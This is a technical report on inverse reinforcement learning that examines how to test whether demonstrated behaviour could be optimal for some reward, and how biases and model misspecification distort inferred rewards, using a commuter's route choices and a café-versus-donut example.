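# Testing whether demonstrated behaviour is optimal before inferring a reward from it

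## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and what is assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone values, from a record of what that person did. Engineers use it when they cannot write a reward down by hand but can watch somebody perform the task. Economists have done much the same since the 1980s in a field called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields as versions of a single problem. Both fields usually assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, for the reward in question. Anyone who wants to rely on an inferred reward therefore first needs to establish whether the behaviour could have been optimal for any plausible reward.

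### A commuter as a decision process

The standard model of a commuter's morning drive to the office is a Markov decision process without a reward, which has five parts. Each state consists of the junction she is at and whatever she knows of the traffic. The actions are the turns open to her. The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. There is also a distribution over starting states, though she always starts at home. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives whatever happens $t$ steps from now a weight of $\gamma^t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

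A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in every state, including states she has never been in. A demonstration is only a record of states and actions, say five mornings' driving, so it usually shows part of a policy. A reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each action in each state, and the value of a policy is the discounted total it can expect to collect:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

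The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when she takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. If she acts optimally afterwards instead, the total is $Q^*(s,a)$.

It helps to separate where a policy takes her from how much she likes being there. The occupancy measure does this. In the form that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use, it is

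$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\}\Big],$$

the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action, scaled so that the frequencies sum to one. The return of a policy, on that scale, is then just the inner product $r \cdot d^\pi$, and the suboptimality gap is the best achievable return minus the return of the demonstrated policy:

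$$\mathrm{gap}(r,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} r\cdot d^{\pi'} - r \cdot d^{\pi}.$$

A reward rationalises the policy if this gap is zero.

Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on four mornings out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth, when there is a jam the commuter cannot foresee. The back road always takes 30. Suppose also that her reward is minus the minutes she spends driving, with no discounting within a trip. The motorway takes 26 minutes on average, so if she always takes the back road, she has a gap of four minutes a trip.

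### The inverse problem, and why it has too many answers

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The two uses they had in mind were teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They assumed optimality in stating the problem and did not set out to test it.

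What worried them was a different difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate an exact description of that set, due to Metelli and colleagues. If the analyst puts no restriction on the form of the reward, then $r$ rationalises $\pi$ exactly when

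$$r(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(a\mid s)=0\} + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$$

for some non-negative $\zeta$ and some function $V$ of the state.

The $\zeta$ term is a penalty on actions the policy never takes. The penalty can be any size, because the commuter's behaviour shows that she avoids a turn but not how bad the turn would have been. The terms in $V$ are known as reward shaping. For example, the commuter might get a bonus for arriving at the bridge and have it deducted, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. Along any route, these bonuses and deductions cancel in pairs, leaving only a term for her starting point. That term is the same for every route, so her ranking of the routes does not change. The ambiguity still matters in practice because, as Rawat and Rust point out, two rewards that differ only by shaping can lead to different behaviour once the transition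 probabilities change, for instance when a new road opens. If $\zeta$ is zero and $V$ is constant, the formula gives the trivial reward, a constant, under which every policy is optimal.

A demonstration can narrow down the reward even less than a full policy does. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) worked through an example on a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, with one reward weight for each colour. The full policy implied that both weights are negative and that grey is worse than white by enough to justify a detour. A single demonstration of the same policy left open the possibility that the two weights are equal. A demonstration starting from the top right-hand cell would have been as informative as the whole policy.

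Analysts restrict the candidates by choosing a reward class, the set of reward functions they allow as explanations. The members of the class that rationalise the behaviour form the feasible reward set. For a known policy, a reward in the class belongs to this set exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

### Three assumptions about the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produced the behaviour. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) calls this assumption the behavioural model. It describes the planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns an agent's reward into a policy. The word "optimal" is often used for three different assumptions about the planner, and the same data can refute one of them without refuting another.

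**Exact optimality** holds if the gap is zero under the person's true reward. Any error violates this assumption, so if the commuter's true reward is minus the minutes, a single morning on the back road is enough to make the assumption false.

**Optimality within a known gap** holds if the demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most $\varepsilon$, a number the analyst obtains separately. Kim and colleagues declare an $\varepsilon$ for each of several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal. Poiani and colleagues instead assume that one demonstrator is optimal and bound how far each of the others falls short of that one in every state. In both cases the bound must be correct and tight enough to rule out some reward functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so a bound that large rules out no reward function in that range.

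**Noisy rationality** replaces the bound with a probability for every action:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,b)\big)}.$$

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how much more. At $\beta = 0$ the commuter picks a route at random. With the four-minute difference above, she takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings if $\beta$ is 0.25 per minute and on 98 per cent if $\beta$ is 1 per minute, and as $\beta$ grows the formula approaches exact optimality. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ changes nothing, and a value of $\beta$ is meaningless without the scale of the reward. (The letters vary between papers. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives this formula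 but calls $\beta$ a temperature, while Rawat and Rust write $1/\sigma$ for it and keep $\beta$ for the discount factor.)

The last two assumptions are related but not equivalent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) considers a person who settles for an expected reward within some error of the best. Among the choice distributions that satisfy this condition, the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no further structure, is the noisy-rational one, with $\beta$ falling as the tolerated error grows. The link depends on choosing the maximum-entropy distribution, and other distributions also satisfy the condition. Suppose the commuter takes the back road every Friday and the motorway on other days, although Friday traffic is no different. She loses 0.8 minutes a trip on average, which is within a declared gap of one minute. Noisy rationality gives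 the back road the same probability on Fridays as on Tuesdays, whatever $\beta$ is, so after a few months her record would count heavily against noisy rationality.

Noisy choices can also be explained without assuming mistakes. In the economists' version, the commuter optimises perfectly, but her reward also depends on temporary circumstances that the analyst cannot see, such as having a parcel to drop off. Rawat and Rust show that, under particular assumptions about how these circumstances are distributed, her choices follow the same formula, with $Q^*$ replaced by a smoothed "soft" Q-value that also allows for such circumstances in future choices. Skalse and Abate treat this soft version (called causal entropy maximisation in the IRL literature) as a separate standard model, alongside optimality and the formula above. A good fit to noisy choices therefore does not by itself show that the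 noise is error.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that more than one reward fits the demonstrated behaviour under each of the three assumptions, whether exact optimality or either noisy model.

### Which reward, and whether there is one

IRL methods are usually used to find which reward explains the behaviour. This report covers the logically prior question of whether any reward in the class explains it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) separates the two questions in the case of observing an adversary's radar. It tests whether the radar is maximising some utility under its constraints and, if so, estimates that utility. The procedure comes from the economics of revealed preference, where one tests whether any utility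 function fits the choices and only then estimates the set of functions that do.

The commuter shows how the questions come apart. Let the reward class contain every reward of the form minus the minutes, minus $c$ for each jam, with $c$ at least zero. If she always takes the back road, any $c$ of 20 or more rationalises her. Now add a ring road that averages 33 minutes and jams as often as the motorway, and suppose that she takes it every day. The motorway beats it by seven minutes whatever $c$ is, so the feasible reward set is empty. No reward in this class makes her optimal. (A wider class, with a term for scenery, might contain one.)

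A standard algorithm run on the ring-road data would not report this. Rawat and Rust describe the common structure: an outer search looks for the reward that fits best, and an inner step solves the decision process for each candidate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a text that uses routes across a city as its example, likewise has IRL seek the parameters that best explain the expert's behaviour. A best candidate can exist even when all the candidates are poor. Fit noisy rationality to the ring-road commuter with $\beta$ at 0.25 per minute, and the most likely reward has $c = 0$. The output is a commuter who cares only about time, from a model that gives about an 11 per cent chance to the thing she does every single day. (If the fit may choose $\beta$ as well, it goes to zero.)

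At the other extreme, an unrestricted class of rewards can make the fit perfect but equally uninformative. Rawat and Rust note that if the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the soft version of noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ reproduces any observed behaviour exactly.

Predicting behaviour accurately does not show that it is optimal either. Rawat and Rust report that an early IRL model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in data held back from the fit. The incorrect predictions might be due to driver error or to preferences that the features left out, and the percentage alone does not show which. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned travellers' route preferences on a much larger scale and obtained a policy that improved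 route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. That is good evidence that the learned reward is useful for recommending routes, but travellers who make systematic mistakes could have produced the same data.

### Evidence from outside the demonstration

Some mistakes cannot be detected from behaviour alone. The commuter who always takes the back road passes the test, because her choice would be optimal if she disliked jams enough. But suppose she says she would rather have a 50-minute drive with a jam than a clear drive of 65 minutes. Then she minds a jam less than 15 extra minutes of driving, and the motorway is on average better for her than a clear drive of 29 minutes, so by her own preferences she has been taking the wrong road.

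Her remark is preference information, meaning evidence about what a person values other than the demonstration. It comes in several forms:

- A comparison records which of two outcomes or courses of action the person prefers.
- A ranking puts several of them in order.
- A quality rating scores a single one, for example six out of ten.
- Expressed regret is a statement, after the fact, that the person wishes they had acted differently.

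People can also err when they compare options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats several kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, as noisy-rational choices, and illustrates how a robot infers the reward poorly when it wrongly assumes that a demonstrator is rational. Language models trained from human feedback also usually learn from comparisons, and according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice is to hold $\beta$ fixed for all the judgements. A stated preference that contradicts a demonstration therefore shows that something is wrong, but doesn't by itself show that the error is in the driving rather than in the answer.

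The analyst first fixes the claim by specifying the environment, the discount factor, the reward class, and which of the three assumptions is being tested. The analyst then chooses a test to suit the data, because a fully known policy, a series of choices under changing budgets and a handful of noisy trajectories each need a different one. Next, the analyst uses preference information to look for errors that no test on behaviour could catch. Interpretation comes last, since an empty feasible set may mean that the commuter chose badly, or only that the analyst did not account for the scenery.

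## How mistakes in behaviour become errors in the inferred reward

An IRL method that assumes behaviour is optimal can adjust only the reward to fit the data, so it accounts for a repeated mistake by inferring a reward that makes the mistake optimal. Suppose the commuter's true reward is minus her travel time in minutes, but she believes the motorway jams every other morning when it really jams one morning in five. She expects the motorway to take 35 minutes on average, so she takes the 30-minute back road every day. An analyst who knows how often the motorway jams, and assumes she knows too, can make her choice optimal only by inferring that she dislikes each jam as much as at least 20 minutes of travel, on top of the delay itself.

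If the aim is only to reproduce the commuter's driving on the same roads, the error hardly matters, as Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It matters when somebody uses the reward to advise her or to predict what she will do under new conditions. Suppose jams become rarer, falling to one morning in ten, and she doesn't notice. The motorway now averages 23 minutes, so an analyst who had inferred a penalty of 30 minutes per jam would predict that she switches to it. She stays on the back road, and only a penalty of at least 70 minutes per jam would now explain that choice.

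### Random and systematic error

The error in the inferred reward depends on the kind of mistake in the behaviour. Random errors scatter choices around the best action, as in noisy rationality, while systematic errors push choices in the same direction each time.

If the commuter has correct beliefs but makes random errors, with a $\beta$ of 0.25 per minute, she takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings. She still takes the better road more often, so the analyst can identify it from a long enough record. Now suppose the analyst wrongly sets $\beta$ to 1. Since only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects her choices, the analyst infers a difference of one unit between the roads when the true difference is four. Every inferred reward is a quarter of its true size, but the order of the rewards is unchanged.

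In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove that assuming the wrong inverse temperature likewise only rescales the inferred reward under the soft version of noisy rationality. Some loss remains however many demonstrations there are, because the soft objective balances reward against randomness and rescaling the reward changes that balance. They show that this loss is at most a constant times $(\beta_{\text{true}}/\beta_{\text{assumed}} - 1)^2$. The squared factor is 0.01 if the true value is 10 per cent above the assumed one, and 0.25 if it is 50 per cent above.

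The result has a proviso that is easy to miss: the reward class must contain the rescaled reward. The class from the commuter's example, minus the minutes and minus $c$ per jam, fixes the weight on minutes at one, so the analyst cannot shrink the whole reward. The only way left to reduce the motorway's advantage from four minutes to one is to set $c$ to 15. In that class, a wrong $\beta$ alone produces a dislike of jams that she does not have. (The argument also needs a single $\beta$ for all situations. If she chooses more carefully on some days than on others, no single rescaling corrects for it.)

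A systematic error can make the inferred reward rank outcomes wrongly even when $\beta$ is right. If the commuter again believes that the motorway jams every other morning, and $\beta$ stays at 0.25, the back road looks five minutes better to her and she takes it on 78 per cent of mornings. An analyst who uses the correct $\beta$ and the true frequency of jams finds that $c = 45$ reproduces her choices exactly, so more data would only increase the analyst's confidence in that value. With $c = 45$, the inferred reward ranks a clear 90-minute drive above a 50-minute drive with a jam, although she would much prefer the 50-minute drive.

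A good fit does not show that the inferred reward is correct. The soft model can fit any behaviour, but as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the reward it implies need not be the person's own if she does not choose as the model assumes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict her smoking well and still be wrong about what she values.

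### The café and the donut store

The main example in Evans and colleagues' paper is about temptation. Alice is walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. She takes the shortest path to the café, comes to one of the branches on the way, and eats there. If the two branches are equally good, no fixed preference among the three places makes this route optimal. She should have kept walking if she preferred the café, or gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started, if she preferred donuts.

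Evans and colleagues explain the route by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference between two outcomes merely because both have come nearer, whereas exponential discounting by $\gamma^t$ never does. They also suppose that Alice is "naive", meaning she plans as though her later self will weigh the options as she does now. The following example uses illustrative values, with $k = 1$, the café worth 8 and a donut worth 5.

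| Option | Value when she sets out | Value at the turning, six steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 8/(1+9) = 0.80 | 8/(1+3) = 2.0 |
| Nearer donut branch | 5/(1+6) = 0.71 | behind her |
| Donut branch on the way | 5/(1+7) = 0.63 | 5/(1+1) = 2.5 |

She sets out for the café because she prefers it to the other two options at the start, but by the time she reaches the turning she prefers the donuts. Someone with the same tastes who foresaw this change, whom Evans and colleagues call "sophisticated", would take a longer route that avoids the second branch.

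Evans and colleagues then worked backwards from behaviour, using a Bayesian model that infers preferences, beliefs, biases and noise together. Applied to Alice's one lunch, and assuming that she knows the area, the model implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

The reversed preference appears when there are several lunches to explain. Over three lunches, the person eats donuts twice and takes the long way round to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and a higher one if the analyst starts by assuming that large random noise is unlikely.

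A probability of 0.59 is weak evidence for the café, and Alice is fictional, so there is no true preference to check it against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent (plus or minus seven points) thought that she preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 31 people who had no background about Alice explained her single route in their own words. Explanations that she didn't know the nearer branch was open, or that she liked the second branch, were more common than temptation. The example does show that the inferred preference depends on the analyst's planner. The same three lunches imply a taste for donuts under one planner and a slight lean towards the café under the other.

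### Biases as changes to the planner

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied many biases at once by writing each as a change to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for an optimal planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

In the equation, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest. A planner can get any part of this calculation wrong.

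| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| The transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
| The transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Gives extra weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones |
| The reward | Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
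| The sum of rewards | Extremal | Pursues the best single moment instead of the total |
| The discounting | Myopia, hyperbolic discounting | Looks only a few steps ahead, or overvalues what is near |

The commuter's false belief about jams is a change to the transition probabilities, and Alice's temptation is a change to the discounting.

Chan and colleagues simulated the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards. Any method for finding out real people's rewards would itself rest on assumptions about their biases. The main tests used 64 possible rewards and 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. For each demonstrator, they computed the exact Bayesian posterior over the rewards and scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. A uniform posterior over 64 rewards has a loss of about 4.16. A posterior that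 is confident and wrong can have a higher loss, since there is no upper limit.

When the analyst assumed Boltzmann noise but the demonstrator had some other bias, inference was sometimes so poor that the analyst would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep the prior. The harm from using the wrong model was far larger than the differences between biases when the model was right. In one example, a walker on a five-by-five grid looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because she cannot see the distant one. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann noise would infer that the nearby reward is not much worse than the distant one, even though her path contains no information about the distant one.

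An approximate model of the bias recovered much of the loss. Knowing the type of bias and guessing its strength was often enough, and treating one form of myopia as another still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. But the analyst has to learn the type of bias, and demonstrations alone cannot in general separate a person's bias from her reward.

More surprisingly, when the analyst knows a bias exactly, biased demonstrations can reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational ones. With demonstrations of 30 steps, this happened at one or more strengths of every type of bias except prospect bias, though many other strengths, especially extreme ones, revealed less. If the commuter is perfectly rational, for example, she takes the motorway every day whether the penalty for a jam is zero or 15 minutes, so an observer cannot tell which penalty applies. If she is noisy, with a known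 $\beta$ of 0.25, she takes it on 73 per cent of mornings when the penalty is zero and 56 per cent when it is 15 minutes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some families of problems, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward and Boltzmann-noisy behaviour identifies it completely.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car has to merge and the driver has one of four possible rewards. An analyst who considers all four equally likely has a log loss of 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward, so the analyst learned almost nothing and the loss was 1.38. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, and the loss fell to 0.69. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of training people to demonstrate short-sightedly.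 However, these results depend on a precise model of the bias, and the demonstrators were simulated from the same model that the analyst used.

### How much a slightly wrong model can cost

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model means a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give different answers for the worst case and for more regular cases. They describe the reward by a vector of parameters $\theta$ and measure its error by squared distance. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true policy and the assumed one, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ.

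In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of behaviour causes a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. For any tolerance, however small, there is a true policy that stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward, and makes each recorded action the person's most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

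The proof changes the policy only at the recorded actions. For a driver, this would mean a distribution over steering angles with a tall, extremely thin spike at each angle in the data. The spikes contain almost no probability, so they barely change the KL divergence. But maximum likelihood depends only on the density at the recorded angles, so the spikes can determine which reward fits best. Such a driver would have a much higher probability density at 12.3 degrees than at 12.4, for no reason. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely in practice, which seems fair.

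Their positive result excludes policies like that by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at no less than some fixed rate $\kappa$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

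where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the analyst's model of it. The average on the right runs over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

Roughly, the assumption says that if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails, and they warn that someone who relies on the bound when the assumption does not hold could infer a very bad reward without knowing it.

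They also bound the divergence itself for two biases, false beliefs about transitions and myopia. In both cases it is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant for an error in the transition probabilities is 80,000. Such a bound shows that the error vanishes as the bias does, but barely limits the error when the bias is of ordinary size.

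The experimental results are more encouraging than the constants. In three grid environments, where simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or were myopic, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than in proportion to the divergence. The human data came from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling craft onto a pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways.

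Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled human play, then gave the analyst a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to that imitation. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This is evidence that a real human bias need not behave like the adversarial one. But the test was an easy version of the problem, because the analyst had only one number to infer and the models were improved by mixing in more of the imitation policy. An analyst who revises a model by guesswork can't be sure that the changes bring it closer to the human policy.

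### Which departures each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate approach the same question without assuming a particular algorithm. They write the analyst's behavioural model as a function $f$ from rewards to policies and the person's true planner as another function $g$. With unlimited data, the analyst infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The model is robust to the difference between $f$ and $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Two rewards count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, so their analysis covers only mistakes that leave the fit perfect, which are the ones a test of optimality would miss.

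One of their lemmas shows that, if $f$ identifies the reward up to equivalence when it is correct, it tolerates a different planner $g$ exactly when $g$ amounts to replacing the person's reward with an equivalent one and then applying $f$. So $f$ tolerates a wrong $\beta$, which only multiplies the reward by a positive constant and leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. It does not tolerate the commuter's false belief, because she behaves like a noisy-rational driver who treats a jam as a 45-minute penalty, and that driver's reward orders the roads differently from hers.

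The lemma also shows why exact optimality is so fragile. Suppose the person chooses evenly among all optimal actions, and the inferred reward only needs to have the right optimal policies. Replacing her reward with an equivalent one doesn't change the optimal actions, so $g$ would have to be the same as $f$. By the stricter standard, the model fails even when it is correct, because rewards that share an optimal policy can rank all the other policies differently. Overall, Skalse and Abate find the optimality model highly sensitive to misspecification, noisy rationality robust to at least moderate misspecification, and the soft version somewhere between.

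None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The bridge bonus from reward shaping helps to explain why the discount factor matters. If the analyst assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ when the commuter's is 0.99, the analyst cannot distinguish the commuter's reward from one with an added bonus of 9 for arriving at the bridge and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. The two terms cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At the commuter's own discount factor, the penalty is worth 9.9 on arrival, so the added terms lower her return by 0.9 at each crossing. If both terms were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel for the analyst but would lower the commuter's return by 900 at each crossing.

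These all-or-nothing standards do not distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced them with a distance between rewards. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ordering of policies, rescale what is left to unit length, and take half the distance between the two results. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. They still found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

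### Where the optimistic and pessimistic results part

The results on myopia seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues bound the error caused by a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate find that no standard model tolerates one. Much of the disagreement comes from which rewards each allows. Hong and colleagues assume that a single $\theta$ fits the data best. Strong log-concavity implies this, because a function that curves downwards everywhere has only one peak. This rules out bridge bonuses of arbitrary size. Skalse and Abate object that the best fit is not unique in most real cases and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds.

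The bridge bonus suggests that identifiability and sensitivity are connected, although Hong and colleagues treat them as separate issues. The bonus is a harmless ambiguity when the analyst assumes the right discount factor, but a wrong discount factor can turn it into an error of any size. The analyst can get closer to the optimistic case by choosing a reward class too narrow to include such terms, but that class may also exclude the true reward.

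The two also count errors differently. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward in the class, while the positive result of Hong and colleagues averages over data from one person with one true reward. Squared distance between parameters is also a doubtful measure. Stating the commuter's reward in seconds instead of minutes changes the parameters a lot without changing any preference, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. They chose a distance between rewards because they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing where someone will use the reward. In some environments, a small difference in the reward leads to a large difference in what to do.

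Even where the optimistic bound holds, an analyst cannot compute it from the demonstrations, because it compares the person's policy with the model's policy at the true reward, which the analyst does not know. Suppose the commuter takes the back road on 78 per cent of mornings and the true reward has $c = 0$. The model predicts 27 per cent at that reward, which gives a KL divergence of 0.56. But the analyst has fitted $c = 45$, where the model predicts 78 per cent, and so measures a divergence of zero.

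## What behaviour alone can and cannot refute

The claim that a policy is optimal for some reward rules out no policy unless the analyst restricts which rewards are allowed. If every reward is allowed, every policy passes the test, even a driver's policy of choosing turns by rolling dice.

### Rewards that rationalise any policy

A constant reward is the simplest example of a reward that behaviour cannot refute. If every action in every state gives the same reward $c$, every policy has a total discounted reward of $c/(1-\gamma)$ and therefore a gap of zero. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the zero reward satisfies the inequalities for optimality in any environment and for any policy, so no experiment can exclude it.

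Normalising the rewards does not necessarily exclude a constant reward. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all states and actions, and a constant reward can meet both conditions. Every demonstrator then has a gap of zero, whatever gap the analyst declared. The set of rewards that fit all the demonstrators is therefore never empty, even if the declared gaps contradict one another. Kim and colleagues treat such rewards as a problem of ambiguity and add further conditions to avoid them.

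Some rewards vary from state to state and still favour no policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward trivial whenever all policies have the same value under it, which is a broader use of the word than in this report. If the commuter's reward consisted only of the bridge bonus and its later deduction, all her routes would have the same value, and excluding only constant rewards would not rule this reward out.

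Even with all of these gone, the analyst can still reward the person for doing whatever she did:

$$r_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(a\mid s) > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under this action-matching reward, $\pi$ collects 1 at every step, the most any policy can collect, so its gap is zero. If $\pi$ is deterministic, any policy that departs from it in a state it reaches collects less, so no other course of action ties with $\pi$. No dislike of jams could rationalise the ring-road commuter's behaviour, but it is optimal if she values turning onto the ring road. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention both the constant reward, which they call pathological, and a close relative of the action-matching reward.

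Noisy behaviour is no easier to refute. The log-probability reward that lets the soft version of noisy rationality fit any behaviour is only one of many. Cao and colleagues prove that, in that model, any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where the analyst may choose the function $v$ freely. They explain this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves $n$ entries undetermined and nothing to check. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same result for policies that change over time, provided the reward may change too. A commuter whose habits drift from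 week to week would pass as well.

### Several environments at once

The action-matching device still works when the same person is observed in several environments and one reward has to account for everything she does. Let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ be her policies in $m$ environments that share their states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities. Let $A(s)$ contain every action she takes in state $s$ in any of them, and set the reward in state $s$ to 1 for actions in $A(s)$ and 0 for all others. Her policy in each environment then collects 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so this single reward rationalises all $m$ policies, whatever the transition probabilities.

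This reward relies on ties. If $A(s)$ contains two actions, the reward makes them equally good, so it cannot explain why she took one in the first environment and the other in the second. With enough environments, $A(s)$ may include every action, and the reward is then constant.

More environments therefore help if the analyst excludes ties. Suppose the motorway jams on 10 per cent of mornings one year, 20 per cent the next and 50 per cent the year after. The commuter knows the figure each year, and she takes the motorway, then the back road, then the motorway again. Let $u_{\text{clear}}$, $u_{\text{jam}}$ and $u_{\text{back}}$ be the values to her of the three kinds of trip, with no restriction on what they are. If the motorway jams with probability $q$, its advantage over the back road is

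$$(1-q)\,u_{\text{clear}} + q\,u_{\text{jam}} - u_{\text{back}},$$

which is a straight line in $q$. No straight line is positive at 0.1, negative at 0.2 and positive again at 0.5, so no reward makes all three choices strictly best. If the analyst allows ties, the line has to be zero everywhere, and the only rewards that fit make a clear motorway, a jammed motorway and the back road equally good.

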